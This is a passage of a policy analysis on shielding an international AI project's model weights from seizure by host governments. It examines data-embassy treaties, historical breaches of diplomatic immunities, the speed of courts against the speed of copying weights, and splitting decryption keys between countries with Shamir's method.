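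The exports clause may be the hardest to complete, because the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan would all have to agree to it, and most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state. The clause on suppliers and customers would be difficult to enforce, since a government can usually find a general law that affects one company more than others.

These protections could also shield a reckless project from safety inspectors. CERN makes its own internal rules, and an AI project with the same freedom could decide for itself which experiments were too dangerous. To address this, the project and its host states could settle safety supervision in a separate agreement, as CERN and its hosts did for radiation. The inspectors could come from several member states and have the power to halt a training run, but no right to take the weights away.

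The agreement would also need a faster way to resolve disputes. Some commercial arbitration rules provide for an emergency arbitrator, who under Stockholm's rules is supposed to decide within five days. A host could copy the weights well before then, so the agreement should set penalties that don't depend on a ruling. For example, the other members could suspend the host's votes and stop its chip deliveries as soon as two thirds of them declared that a seizure had begun.

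## Data embassies as a model for protecting weights abroad

A host agreement can protect a room of servers instead of an organisation. In a data embassy, one state stores its data on servers in another, protected by treaty. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement on 20 June 2017. Data embassies are the closest existing model for keeping an AI project's weights abroad, although Estonia had a quite different concern.

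### Why Estonia wanted servers in Luxembourg

Estonia has no paper records of its laws, land registry or other key national matters, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) traces the country's data embassy to the large cyberattacks it suffered in 2007. Euronews (2019) describes the embassy's purpose as keeping the government and core public services running if somebody wiped out the main servers at home. The embassy was therefore meant to protect Estonia's own government, whether the attacker was a hacker or a foreign army.

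Estonia planned to back up ten priority databases first, including the treasury's payment system and the registers of population, land, businesses, pensions and identity documents (OpenGov Asia's *Estonian government approves agreement with Luxembourg*, 2017). The site can also run the most critical services, according to e-Estonia's *Data Embassy*. The data embassy is small by AI standards. Estonia budgeted €2.2 million for the first five years (StrategEast's *Estonia to open first data embassy in Luxembourg*), and a lawyer for the Estonian government told Microsoft that the embassy would look like a regular server room.

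Estonia chose Luxembourg for its data embassy partly because the Luxembourg state owns data centres with the highest reliability rating, Tier 4, and Estonia had none (Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*).

### What the treaty protects

The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill to approve the treaty in Luxembourg's parliament, contains the treaty's full English text. Article 3 makes the premises inviolable, and no Luxembourg official, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police", may enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or a similar emergency that needs immediate action. The treaty has no exception for national security like the one in CERN's agreement with Switzerland.

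Estonia's equipment and software licences have immunity from every form of legal process. All the "data and information systems" that Estonia stores in the room count as its archives, so Luxembourg may not search or requisition them. This wording would settle whether weights are archives, since weights on Estonia's servers would clearly be data.

In return for rent, Luxembourg must provide the room in working condition and give Estonia's representative access to it. It must protect the room as well as it protects its own facilities, which means meeting NATO's standards of physical security, according to the government's explanatory note. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send data storage devices by diplomatic courier. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict those communications. If an event beyond either side's control cuts the connection, the room gets the same priority as a diplomatic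 mission.

Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, exaggerated when he told Euronews that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". According to the explanatory note to Luxembourg's parliament, the data centre is not an embassy in law and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. Estonia rents the space. International and EU law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's law fills the gaps. The treaty gives people no immunity, so Luxembourg's police could arrest an Estonian technician on the way to work, though they could not follow the technician inside.

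Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then give the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it can't identify one, it has to guard them as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia comes for them. This requirement would matter most after an invasion or a coup, when more than one group might claim to be the government.

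### Monaco, Saudi Arabia and the World Economic Forum

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it on 9 November 2022 (DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022)). Monaco covers about two square kilometres, so a local disaster would also hit any backup kept at home. Monaco keeps a duplicate of its government cloud in Luxembourg (Monaco Life's *Monaco establishes its first e-Embassy in Luxembourg*), and Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* reports that the storage is complete.

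Both of these embassies are in use and hold government data. Saudi Arabia has proposed a more commercial version. In April 2025 its communications regulator, CST, published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would create three classes of protected data centre, two of them aimed at major AI and cloud companies. A hub could be a whole data centre or a physically separate part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) compares the three classes, and Al Tamimi & Company (2025) summarise what happens when an arrangement ends.

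| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A foreign government | A foreign operator, for itself or its subscribers | Customers of a Saudi-based provider |
| Does it need a treaty with Saudi Arabia? | Yes | Yes | No, only Saudi approval |
| Whose law governs the contents? | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
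| Protection after termination | As long as the treaty provides | As long as the treaty provides | 120 days or a similar transition period |

The draft mentions AI only in its title, as O'Connell (2025) points out in *KSA*, and does not regulate it. But a virtual hub protects content that includes software, applications and data, so the protection could cover a model. Private hubs would have immunities for their staff as well as their premises and data, which is more than Luxembourg gives Estonia.

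The Saudi government could escape its promises more easily than Luxembourg could. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, its Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Saudi officials could also enter a private hub in a national emergency. In a virtual hub, they could act against content that they reasonably believed might harm the kingdom or interfere in another state's affairs. A government could easily argue that a model that is good at hacking meets this test.

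The draft has not become law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026. Bahrain already has a law, passed in 2018, that lets foreign law apply to approved cloud services on its territory. Such a law is quicker to arrange than a treaty, but the host's parliament can repeal it.

In May 2026, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a framework for what they call digital embassies. It is non-binding guidance for negotiators, covering political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and day-to-day operations. Among other things, it recommends that guests be free to encrypt everything without giving the keys to an intermediary, that operators log every request the host makes for data, and that both sides rehearse moving the work elsewhere.

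The framework covers AI more clearly than the other arrangements do. It extends the data embassy idea from storage to computing power, which it defines as the capacity to train and run AI models. But it has no separate rules for weights, and it describes the newer Saudi and Bahraini schemes as suited to "non-sensitive data", whereas the weights of a leading model are highly sensitive.

### Who would be the guest?

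The Estonian treaty protects data that the Estonian government stores on its own equipment. If the United States had the same treaty with Luxembourg and Anthropic wanted to use it, Anthropic would first have to give its weights to the American government. For a company that fears seizure by that government, this would be worse than having no data embassy.

Saudi Arabia's extended hub would let a company run its own servers, but the company's home government would have to sign the treaty and guarantee the company's compliance. That government could presumably refuse to sign, or threaten to withdraw later.

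A company could use a virtual hub without a treaty, but it could choose only the law of a state where it is domiciled or incorporated. For Anthropic, that would be American law. American courts could order the Saudi provider to produce the weights, and the Saudi authorities would help enforce a final order. Without the hub, the United States might need Saudi Arabia's agreement in each case. Anthropic could set up a Swiss subsidiary and make it the customer, but Anthropic's managers in San Francisco would still have to obey American orders.

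An international organisation would be better suited to this arrangement, because no single government could act on its behalf. According to Luxembourg's explanatory note, international organisations already have data centres in the country. If MacAskill's nine founding states created such an organisation, it could store the weights in Luxembourg as its own archives. The organisation's rules, rather than any one founder's law, would then determine who could remove them.

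The choice of guest also matters for his plan to put half of the project's compute outside the United States. If the foreign sites were American data embassies, the United States would have legal control of both halves. Canadian or Dutch police would have promised not to enter the data centres meant to balance American power.

### If the guest state orders the weights handed over

Suppose a new Estonian government decided to take a model that its predecessor had stored in Luxembourg for a group of partner countries. It would send Luxembourg the name of a new authorised representative through diplomatic channels. Luxembourg would have to admit the representative, who could then copy the weights to a drive or send them to Estonia over the network. Luxembourg's police could not enter to stop the copying, and the ban on restricting communications would prevent Luxembourg from blocking the transfer.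 The partner countries would have no rights under the treaty because they are not parties to it.

Luxembourg might object under Article 7, which forbids using the premises for anything incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law. That would lead to arbitration, but appointing the arbitrators alone could take more than three months, and the copying would be over by then. Giving notice to end the agreement would take two years, after which Luxembourg would have to hand everything to the same representative.

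A data embassy therefore protects the weights from the state that hosts the servers and strengthens the control of the state that owns the embassy. Estonia created its data embassy for this purpose. Whether this helps an AI project depends on which of the two governments is more likely to attempt a seizure.

A data embassy can still be useful to a government that fears being shut out by a partner. If Japan were entitled to a copy of the project's model and kept it in Luxembourg, Japan would still have that copy if the American government later seized the data centres in the United States. Luxembourg would have promised not to touch it. In the worked example with 100 units of compute, this would spare the partners months of retraining. But Japan could also use the copy to leave the project and compete with it.

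To stop a guest from acting alone, the agreement would have to change the host's duties, for example by requiring Luxembourg to refuse access unless the representative brought signed consent from six of the nine founders. The founders would then have to trust Luxembourg to check the signatures and resist pressure from the largest founder. Encrypting the stored copy and splitting the keys between countries would reduce their dependence on Luxembourg.

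### Storing a model and running one

Two terabytes of weights take up a small part of one server. Even with older versions, the code and a good deal of training data, a backup might need only a few racks, much like Estonia's.

A small site could also run one copy of the model. A current Nvidia rack with 72 chips has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the weights and many users' conversations. It draws roughly 120 kilowatts and costs around $3 million, which is more than Estonia's five-year budget for the entire data embassy. A few of these racks could keep a model available to government offices in an emergency, but they could not serve hundreds of millions of users or train a successor quickly enough to be useful.

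A one-gigawatt data centre could power about 7,000 of them. All of Luxembourg uses only around 0.7 gigawatts of electricity on average, and it imports most of that, mainly from Germany. A German government that had not signed the data embassy agreement could therefore threaten the supply. Saudi Arabia has more room to build, but *Saudi Arabia's data center race* (Diaaeddine, 2026) puts the capacity of all its data centres at about 440 megawatts in 2025. A single Amazon project, which Leicht described in March 2026 as Anthropic's, was planned to have five times that capacity.

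The host can put pressure on a data centre of this size in many ways without entering the building. The largest AI data centres can use about 19 million litres of water a day, as much as a town of 50,000 people, according to the World Economic Forum. A single training site may need 200 acres of land. The host can delay a permit for a new power line, ration water in a drought or hold replacement chips at customs. The Estonian treaty has no clause on importing equipment and sets no minimum supply of electricity, although the phrase "full working condition" must imply some supply.

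The shortage may also be real. At a Davos session in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that limited water and energy restrict data centre construction (Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026)). An elected government would struggle to keep a foreign project running while its own citizens had power cuts, and an arbitrator would find it hard to tell whether the government was using the shortage as an excuse. The World Economic Forum suggests time-limited protections so that a surge in the host's own demand does not displace its guests. The Saudi draft leaves promises about connections and resources to each treaty.

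A stored copy is much less exposed to this kind of pressure. Encrypted drives keep their contents without electricity, and under a treaty like Estonia's, a courier could carry them to another country. The project would still need enough chips there to run the model.

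## Whether immunities have held when a host state wanted to break them

Luxembourg has never had a reason to enter Estonia's server room by force, so nobody knows how well the treaty protecting it would hold. Since the 1930s, however, several governments have wanted something that an older immunity protected, and whether the immunity held depended a good deal on whether anyone could stop them.

### The American attempt to close the PLO's office

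In 1974 the UN General Assembly invited the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to attend its sessions as an observer, and the PLO opened an office in New York, outside the UN's grounds. In December 1987 Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which declared the PLO a terrorist organisation and made it illegal for the PLO to keep an office in the United States. President Reagan signed the act on 22 December, and it was due to take effect 90 days later.

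The PLO's staff had no diplomatic immunity. The office relied for protection on the 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters, which forbids American authorities to obstruct people whom the UN has invited on official business. The State Department agreed with the UN that closing the office would break the agreement, and had told Congress so before the vote. But in March 1988 the Attorney General decided that the Act required him to close it anyway.

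Under the headquarters agreement, three arbitrators settle disputes. The UN named one, but the United States named none, arguing at first that no dispute existed because nobody had yet enforced the Act. On 2 March the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the United States had to take part. In *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988), the court answered unanimously 55 days later, on 26 April, that the United States did have to, but it still did not arbitrate.

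An American judge kept the office open. The government had sued the PLO on the day the Act took effect, and the US attorney in Manhattan, Rudolph Giuliani, had promised that nobody would enforce it before the court ruled. On 29 June Judge Edmund Palmieri decided that the Act did not apply to the PLO's UN mission. He wrote in his opinion, annexed to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*, that he could not order the government to arbitrate, because that was a matter of foreign policy. He relied on the American rule that a treaty gives way to a later act of Congress only if the two clearly conflict, and he found no clear sign that Congress had meant to override this one. The Act banned PLO offices "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary" but did not mention treaties, although another part of the same legislation did. In August the government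 decided not to appeal.

The immunity held, and the office stayed open throughout the eight-month dispute. But Congress could probably have closed it by adding one sentence to the Act to make its intent explicit. Palmieri described an 1884 precedent in which the Supreme Court read a law against Chinese immigration narrowly so that it would not breach a treaty with China. Four years later Congress rewrote the law to leave no doubt, and the Court upheld it.

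The PLO's victory was also narrow. In November 1988 the State Department refused a visa to the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the General Assembly. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva for a few days in December so that he could speak, but an AI project could not move a data centre in this way.

### UNRWA's buildings in East Jerusalem

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had its headquarters, several schools and a training centre in East Jerusalem, which Israel captured in 1967 and treats as its own territory. The UN regards the area as occupied. In January 2024 Israel alleged that UNRWA employees had joined the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The UN investigated and dismissed nine people who it said might have been involved. Israel did not think this was enough. On 28 October 2024 its parliament passed two laws, one banning UNRWA from what Israel considers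 its territory and the other banning Israeli officials from dealing with the agency.

Israel joined the UN's convention on privileges and immunities in 1949 without reservations, and the convention covered UNRWA's buildings. Israel nonetheless told the agency on 24 January 2025 to leave its East Jerusalem buildings within six days. Israel's Supreme Court declined to stop the laws behind the order from taking effect.

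In December 2024, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice to advise "with the utmost urgency" on Israel's obligations to the UN. Ten months later, in *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), ten of the eleven judges found that Israel had to respect the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's. The obligation continues during armed conflict, and a state with complaints about an agency must use the convention's dispute procedure instead of acting on its own judgement. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde dissented because she thought the majority had given too little weight to Israel's security concerns and that Israel's laws were compatible with international law.

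The court said that UN bodies can be present and operate on a state's own territory only with that state's consent. Israel could not simply withdraw its consent in East Jerusalem because it was an occupying power there. A state hosting an AI project would almost always be acting on its own territory, so the project would need a long notice period in its host agreement to avoid being told to leave within days.

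Israel's Foreign Ministry said that it "categorically rejects" the opinion, as reported in UN News' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025). The opinion was only advisory, and the court had not been asked whether Israel was already in breach. Israel went further over the following months:

- On 8 December 2025, about seven weeks after the opinion, Israeli officials entered UNRWA's headquarters compound in Sheikh Jarrah. Middle East Eye quotes a letter in which the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called this a clear violation of the convention.
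- The same month, parliament amended the laws to cut off water and electricity to UNRWA's buildings in East Jerusalem and to authorise the seizure of the headquarters and the Kalandia training centre.
- On 8 January 2026 Guterres wrote to the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. According to Nichols (2026), he warned that he could take Israel to the International Court of Justice unless it repealed the laws and returned the property.
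- On 20 January Israeli forces brought bulldozers into the compound and demolished buildings, according to the *Statement by the United Nations Country Team in the Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2026). Guterres sent Netanyahu another warning about the court some three weeks later (Ynetnews' *UN chief threatens legal action against Israel over demolition of UNRWA compound*).
- In May Israel decided to put military facilities on the site, which UN Geneva's *Guterres condemns Israeli move to militarise seized compound in occupied East Jerusalem* (2026) describes as a further breach.
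- On 25 August Israeli forces took over the Kalandia centre, where 24 staff were preparing for the new school year. They searched the site and held the staff for a time.

The Kalandia training centre was the last UNRWA facility still operating in East Jerusalem (UN News, *After Israeli seizure of Kalandia training centre, UNRWA warns of impact*, 2026). Netanyahu justified the seizure by saying that UNRWA employees had been involved in terrorism (i24NEWS, *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem*, 2026). The UN's acting envoy, Alakbarov, cited the court's opinion and asked Israel to withdraw (*Statement by the United Nations Special Coordinator for the Middle East Peace*, 2026). A month later, Guterres was still asking member states to act, and told them that Israel had also stopped issuing visas to the agency's staff (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for support for relief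 agency for Palestine refugees*, 2026).

UNRWA had a clearer legal case than the PLO, whose office was not UN property. But no Israeli court would enforce the convention against the two laws, and the states that supported the agency did not impose consequences serious enough to change Israel's mind. The government had campaigned publicly to end UNRWA's work in the city and saw this as an aim in itself. It had already accepted most of the diplomatic damage by the time the court gave its opinion.

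### UN staff and servers in Sanaa

The Houthis, an armed movement supported by Iran, have controlled Yemen's capital, Sanaa, since 2014. Few governments recognise them, so they are not a host state in the ordinary sense. But they run the police and prisons, and anyone who works in Sanaa needs their permission. An AI project could be in a similar position if a coup or civil war replaced the government that signed its host agreement.

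Yemen is a party to the UN convention, and the Houthis say they respect it. After a wave of arrests in 2025, they argued that immunity does not protect spies. The argument has some basis, because the convention covers only what staff do in their official capacity. But the secretary-general has the authority to decide what that includes, and the Houthis made the decision themselves.

The Houthis in Yemen detained two UN employees in 2021 and thirteen more in June 2024. That August they made the UN's human rights office in Sanaa hand over its keys and took its documents, furniture and vehicles. A year later, after an Israeli air strike killed their prime minister, they raided the offices of the UN's food and children's agencies and arrested more people. In October 2025 they entered a UN residential compound, questioned the staff inside, and left with phones, computers and servers. By December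 the UN counted 69 employees in detention, all of them Yemeni. Some had been held since 2021, and another employee had died in custody that February.

The UN had no local court to go to. It suspended work in one northern province, moved its senior coordinator to the southern city of Aden, and kept asking for its staff back. Its strongest means of pressure was to stop delivering aid, which would have harmed millions of people who had no say in the arrests. An AI project would have less trouble with this, since cutting off a host's access to a chatbot does less harm than cutting off its food. However, the archives clause did not stop the raiders from taking the UN's servers, and after that only encryption could keep the data on them private.

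Foreign staff fared better than their Yemeni colleagues. The Houthis let the international employees from the October raid leave the country within days, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with a dozen governments at once or because they had less use for foreigners. Local engineers at an AI project would be exposed in the same way as the Yemeni staff, and host agreements often give local employees weaker protection too.

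### American sanctions on a court in The Hague

Another country can harm an organization even if the host state keeps all its promises. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide, sits in The Hague under an agreement with the Netherlands. Its member states have also promised it immunities by treaty. The United States is not a member and has made no such promise.

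In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Netanyahu. On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the court's officials, objecting to its investigations of Americans and Israelis. By the end of the year his administration had sanctioned eight judges, the prosecutor and his two deputies. The sanctions freeze their property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. The United States did not sanction the court as a whole in 2025.

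Private companies, including some in Europe, then did most of the enforcement. The Associated Press reported that the prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account and that British banks had blocked his accounts. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that he had lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. European banks may have no legal duty to obey American sanctions, but they need access to dollars.

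The court prepared for worse by paying staff in advance, in case its bank stopped handling salaries, and by looking for other suppliers of banking services and software. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German product. An AI project could copy this hedge for its email and payroll, but advanced chips have no comparable substitute.

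The Netherlands had limited means to help. It could protect the building, admit the staff and refuse to enforce American measures itself. It could also arrange an account with a public bank or guarantee a private one against losses, although a bank that lost its access to dollars might lose more than any guarantee would cover. For anything more, it needed the European Union. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws that the European Commission has listed. Slovenia, whose citizen Beti Hohler was among the first judges the United States sanctioned, asked for the sanctions to be added, but the Commission did not add them in 2025.

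The statute might not have achieved much. The EU added the American sanctions on Iran to the statute's list in 2018, and Swift suspended Iranian banks a few months later anyway. A bank that must choose between a European fine and exclusion from the American financial system will usually choose the fine, or find another reason to close the account.

American courts gave some relief to Americans affected by the sanctions. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing them against two human rights advocates who wanted to keep helping the prosecutor, because enforcement probably violated the advocates' freedom of speech. The ruling came about five months after the president's order and gave no relief to the judges in The Hague.

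The court kept its warrant for Netanyahu in 2025, so the United States did not get what it wanted then either. A court can keep working with worse software and unhappy judges because it mainly needs people, rooms and documents. An AI project in The Hague would be far more exposed because it would depend on American chips and cloud companies, and Washington could restrict these as quickly as it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

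### Czechoslovakia's gold and the Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements had the strongest immunities of any organisation discussed so far, and they held through the Second World War. From 1940 Axis-controlled territory almost surrounded Switzerland, and the bank, in Basel, was within walking distance of the German border. Its staff moved to the mountains for a few months that year, when a German invasion seemed likely. Neither Switzerland nor Germany seized the bank, which stayed open throughout the war with an American president, Thomas McKittrick, and employees from countries that were fighting each other.

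The bank's legal protection probably explains only part of this. Germany found the bank useful and kept paying interest on the bank's prewar investments there. After 1945 it turned out that some of the gold used for these payments had been stolen from the Belgian and Dutch central banks, and the bank returned 3.7 tonnes. If Germany had seized the bank, it would have lost a respectable channel to international finance.

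The worst failure of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) had come a year earlier and involved no breach of its immunities. German troops entered Prague on 15 March 1939. Three days later a representative of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, made the directors of the Czechoslovak central bank sign two orders about gold in London. One was for the BIS to move 23 tonnes, which it held for the Czechoslovak bank at the Bank of England, into the account it kept there for the Reichsbank. The other was for the Bank of England to transfer about 27 tonnes that the Czechoslovak bank held there in its own name.

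The Bank for International Settlements carried out the first order within days. The signatures were genuine, and the bank's management treated the request as ordinary business from a member. The governor of the French central bank tried to stop the transfer, but his British counterpart, Montagu Norman, would not join him. Germany soon disposed of the gold. The second order failed because Britain had blocked Czechoslovak assets.

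The gold protected by an international treaty was lost, while the gold protected only by ordinary English law was saved. When members of parliament asked why the government had not intervened, the chancellor, John Simon, replied that his lawyers thought the government was barred from doing so. In the treaties of 1930 and 1936, Britain had promised not to interfere with the bank's property, including property the bank held for others. An immunity written to protect depositors from governments like Simon's therefore prevented his government from protecting one of them.

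A commission set up by the Allies returned part of the gold that Germany had taken from Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia received about six tonnes in 1948 and another 18 in 1982, 43 years after the transfer.

The bank refused to hand over gold in 1940, after the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and their central banks asked it to transfer their gold to the Soviet state bank. It took legal advice before refusing, and kept the gold until the three countries became independent again in the early 1990s. The orders were much like the one from Prague and the treaties were the same, but the bank responded differently because someone in Basel had asked whether the members were still acting freely.

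An AI project with several member governments could face the same problem. If an army occupied one of MacAskill's nine founding countries, or a larger founder threatened its government, the country's representative might still arrive with valid credentials and vote as instructed. A treaty could allow the other members to suspend a captured member's rights, but they would have to agree quickly that it had been captured, possibly while the state responsible was taking part in the discussion.

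### When immunities hold

| Case | Main protection | Who could have stopped it? | Time until a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLO office, 1987–88 | UN headquarters agreement | An American judge, who did | Six months from signing of the Act to judgment; the office never closed |
| UNRWA in East Jerusalem, 2024–26 | UN convention | Israel's Supreme Court, which declined | Ten months for an opinion; Israel still held the Kalandia centre in September 2026 |
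| UN staff and premises in Sanaa, since 2021 | UN convention | Nobody in Sanaa | None for 69 people by December 2025 |
| Sanctions on the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Host agreement and treaty, neither binding on the United States | American judges, for Americans | Five months for two advocates; none for the judges that year |
| Czechoslovak gold, 1939 | Treaties of 1930 and 1936 | The bank itself, which obeyed the order | 43 years for the largest repayment |

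Immunity worked best in New York, where the government had little to gain, cared about its standing as the UN's host and obeyed its own judges. Closing a small office would have pleased Congress but would not have made the United States more powerful. The State Department opposed the closure from the start, and nobody in the government seems to have considered ignoring Palmieri's ruling.

The Israeli case shows that independent courts alone are not enough to protect an immunity. Judges in most countries apply their own legislature's laws, and a treaty helps only where those laws leave room for it. The PLO benefited from a vague statute, whereas the laws against UNRWA named it explicitly. A government that wanted an AI project badly enough could presumably get a clearly worded law through its parliament, and it might not need a new law if the executive can already requisition property.

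The wartime bank is the main exception among the institutions that survived, because the stakes were high and no court could have restrained Germany. It survived partly because it was more useful intact. An AI project might survive the same way for a while if its host depended on services that a seizure would stop. But the bank was useful because of its contacts on both sides of the war, which Germany could not have acquired by occupying its building. A host that seized an AI project's weights and chips would have much of what made the project useful.

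### Why the record may be too encouraging

Hundreds of international organisations have immunities, and very few have lost a building or a server to their hosts. This record doesn't establish that a host would leave an AI project alone, because most of these organisations have little to seize beyond desks, meeting rooms and files on subjects like postal rates. If a government breaks its promises only when it would gain more than it would lose, a host that has never seized such offices might still seize a leading AI model, which could be valuable enough to outweigh the consequences.

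States also choose what to hand over, and they rarely give an international organisation something that they or their neighbours would badly want to take back. The valuable assets are therefore missing from the record, and reading more treaties does not correct this selection bias.

Some organisations have held assets of great monetary value. The International Monetary Fund owns about 2,800 tonnes of gold, worth several hundred billion dollars at recent prices, and keeps it in depositories in the United States, Britain, France and India. None of these states has seized it. But the United States already owns about 8,100 tonnes, and another 2,800 would hardly change its position in the world. Denying the gold to everyone else would also not make it worth more to the United States.

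The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal suppliers cut them off. It can hold up to 90 tonnes, enough to fuel one large reactor. The reserve looks closer to an AI project, since the material is strategic and sits on one state's territory under a host agreement. But it is a poor test of whether immunities hold, because the Agency sensibly chose a host with almost no reason to steal it. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country, and the reserve would need much more enrichment to be usable in a bomb.

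No protected organisation seems to have held something that could give its host a decisive advantage over other states. The Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946, would have been the first, but governments never created it.

The cases above may also make immunities look worse than they are. Disputes get into court reports and newspapers, but there is usually no public record when a minister asks whether the police could enter a building and drops the idea on hearing that they could not. And UNRWA had few allies willing to make sacrifices for it. The partners in an AI project might include states essential to the chip supply chain, and a seizure would take their own money and models, so they would probably respond much more strongly than anyone did over the Kalandia centre. An immunity might then be useful mainly because it makes the breach obvious, as the 1946 consultants hoped their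 treaty would do for atomic plants. The deterrent would still be the partners' ability to withhold chips, and a treaty can only help them agree on when to do so.

### Months for a court, minutes for a copy

A government could copy an AI project's weights long before a court ruled on whether it had breached the project's immunity. Two terabytes of weights take under half an hour to copy over a ten-gigabit connection, and about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. The government would also have to get into the building and find someone with the right passwords, so the whole operation might take a day. The International Court of Justice took 55 days to give its opinion in the PLO case, even though it expedited the proceedings.

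The court can move faster in disputes between states. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The next day the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that same day. In 2001 the court ruled that its order had been binding and that the United States had broken it.

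An organisation could not have used this procedure itself, because only states can be parties to such cases. The partner governments in an AI project could use it if the host had accepted the court's jurisdiction in their treaty. They might get an order in a day or two if they noticed the seizure at once, but they would not know to seek one if the host copied the weights secretly.

A slow judgment can still matter if the model keeps its value for long enough. If a seized model stayed ahead of its competitors for six months, an opinion that took as long as the one in 1988 would arrive with about four months left, while one that took as long as the UNRWA opinion would arrive four months too late. Even if the opinion came in time, nobody could verify that the government had obeyed an order to delete its copies.

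Legal remedies work better for data centres than for weights, because a state can't copy a data centre. In the worked example with 100 units of compute, a host that seized half the chips and had the weights would need twelve months to train the next model. If a domestic court made it return the chips after six months, as Palmieri's ruling might suggest is possible, the host would have finished only half the training. The project could then resume work in its own building, provided the building was intact. Legal remedies also work better for people, since a court can order an engineer's release or the return of a passport, and the engineer can then leave. But if the host had copied the weights on the first day, it could have run the current model for all six months and would still have it after returning the chips.

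## Splitting the keys to the weights between countries

A government that copies encrypted weights gets two terabytes of data it can't use without the key. If no single country had the key, it would matter much less that copying is fast and courts are slow. MacAskill's rule that six of the nine founders must agree to decryption relies on no single country having the key. Dividing a key is easy, and cryptographers have known how to do it for decades. Using the model afterwards is harder, because chips have to decrypt the weights before they can run them at a reasonable speed.

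### Shamir's method with three countries

An encryption key is a large random number, usually 256 bits long. A project could cut the key into pieces and give one to each country, but then each country would know part of the key, and losing one piece would make the model unrecoverable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems. It works because two points fix a straight line but one point does not.

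Suppose the secret is 7, and countries A, B and C should each get a share so that any two of them can recover it. All the sums are modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. Whoever makes the shares picks a random slope from 0 to 12, say 4, which gives the line y = 7 + 4x. The secret is the value of y at x = 0, and the shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

- A gets 7 + 4 = 11.
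- B gets 7 + 8 = 15, which becomes 2.
- C gets 7 + 12 = 19, which becomes 6.

If A and B cooperate, they see y change by 2 − 11 = −9 in one step, which is 4 modulo 13, so the slope is 4. Going back one step from A's share gives the secret, 11 − 4 = 7. A and C are two steps apart and see a change of −5, which is 8 modulo 13. That is also 4 per step, so they get the same secret.

A learns nothing about the secret from its own share. If the secret were 0, a slope of 11 would produce that share; if it were 1, a slope of 10 would, and so on for all 13 possible secrets. Each secret fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so A still has 13 equally good guesses, no matter how fast its computers are.

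For a threshold of six, the line becomes a curve defined by six numbers, which are the secret and five random ones. It takes six points to determine the curve, and someone with only five can't rule out any possible secret. A real system uses a prime larger than any possible key, and each share is about as long as the key, so it fits on a slip of paper.

The holders can also renew their shares without changing the secret, by adding a random line that passes through zero. If they add y = 5x, A's share becomes 3, B's 12 and C's 8. Any two of the new shares still give 7, but A's old share and B's new one give 10. A spy who steals one share before a renewal and another after it therefore can't combine them to recover the secret.

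A split key is vulnerable when the shares are made and when they are combined, because whoever does either knows the whole key. Well-known protocols solve the first problem by letting the holders generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it. The second is harder to avoid, because some machine must eventually be able to decrypt the weights.

### Splitting the weights or the computation instead

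A project could also divide the weights themselves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes proposals for "model splitting", in which each party holds some of the weights and none can run the model alone. In a version from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), one internationally monitored data centre does a small but essential part of the calculation, such as a single layer.

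Splitting a model's layers between countries needs no cryptography, but a country with all the other layers could try to train a replacement for the missing one. Martic and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 on image-recognition and game-playing models. They found that the difficulty of replacing missing weights depended less on their number than on their type and position. Those models were tiny by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence of how long a frontier model with one layer missing would stay unusable.

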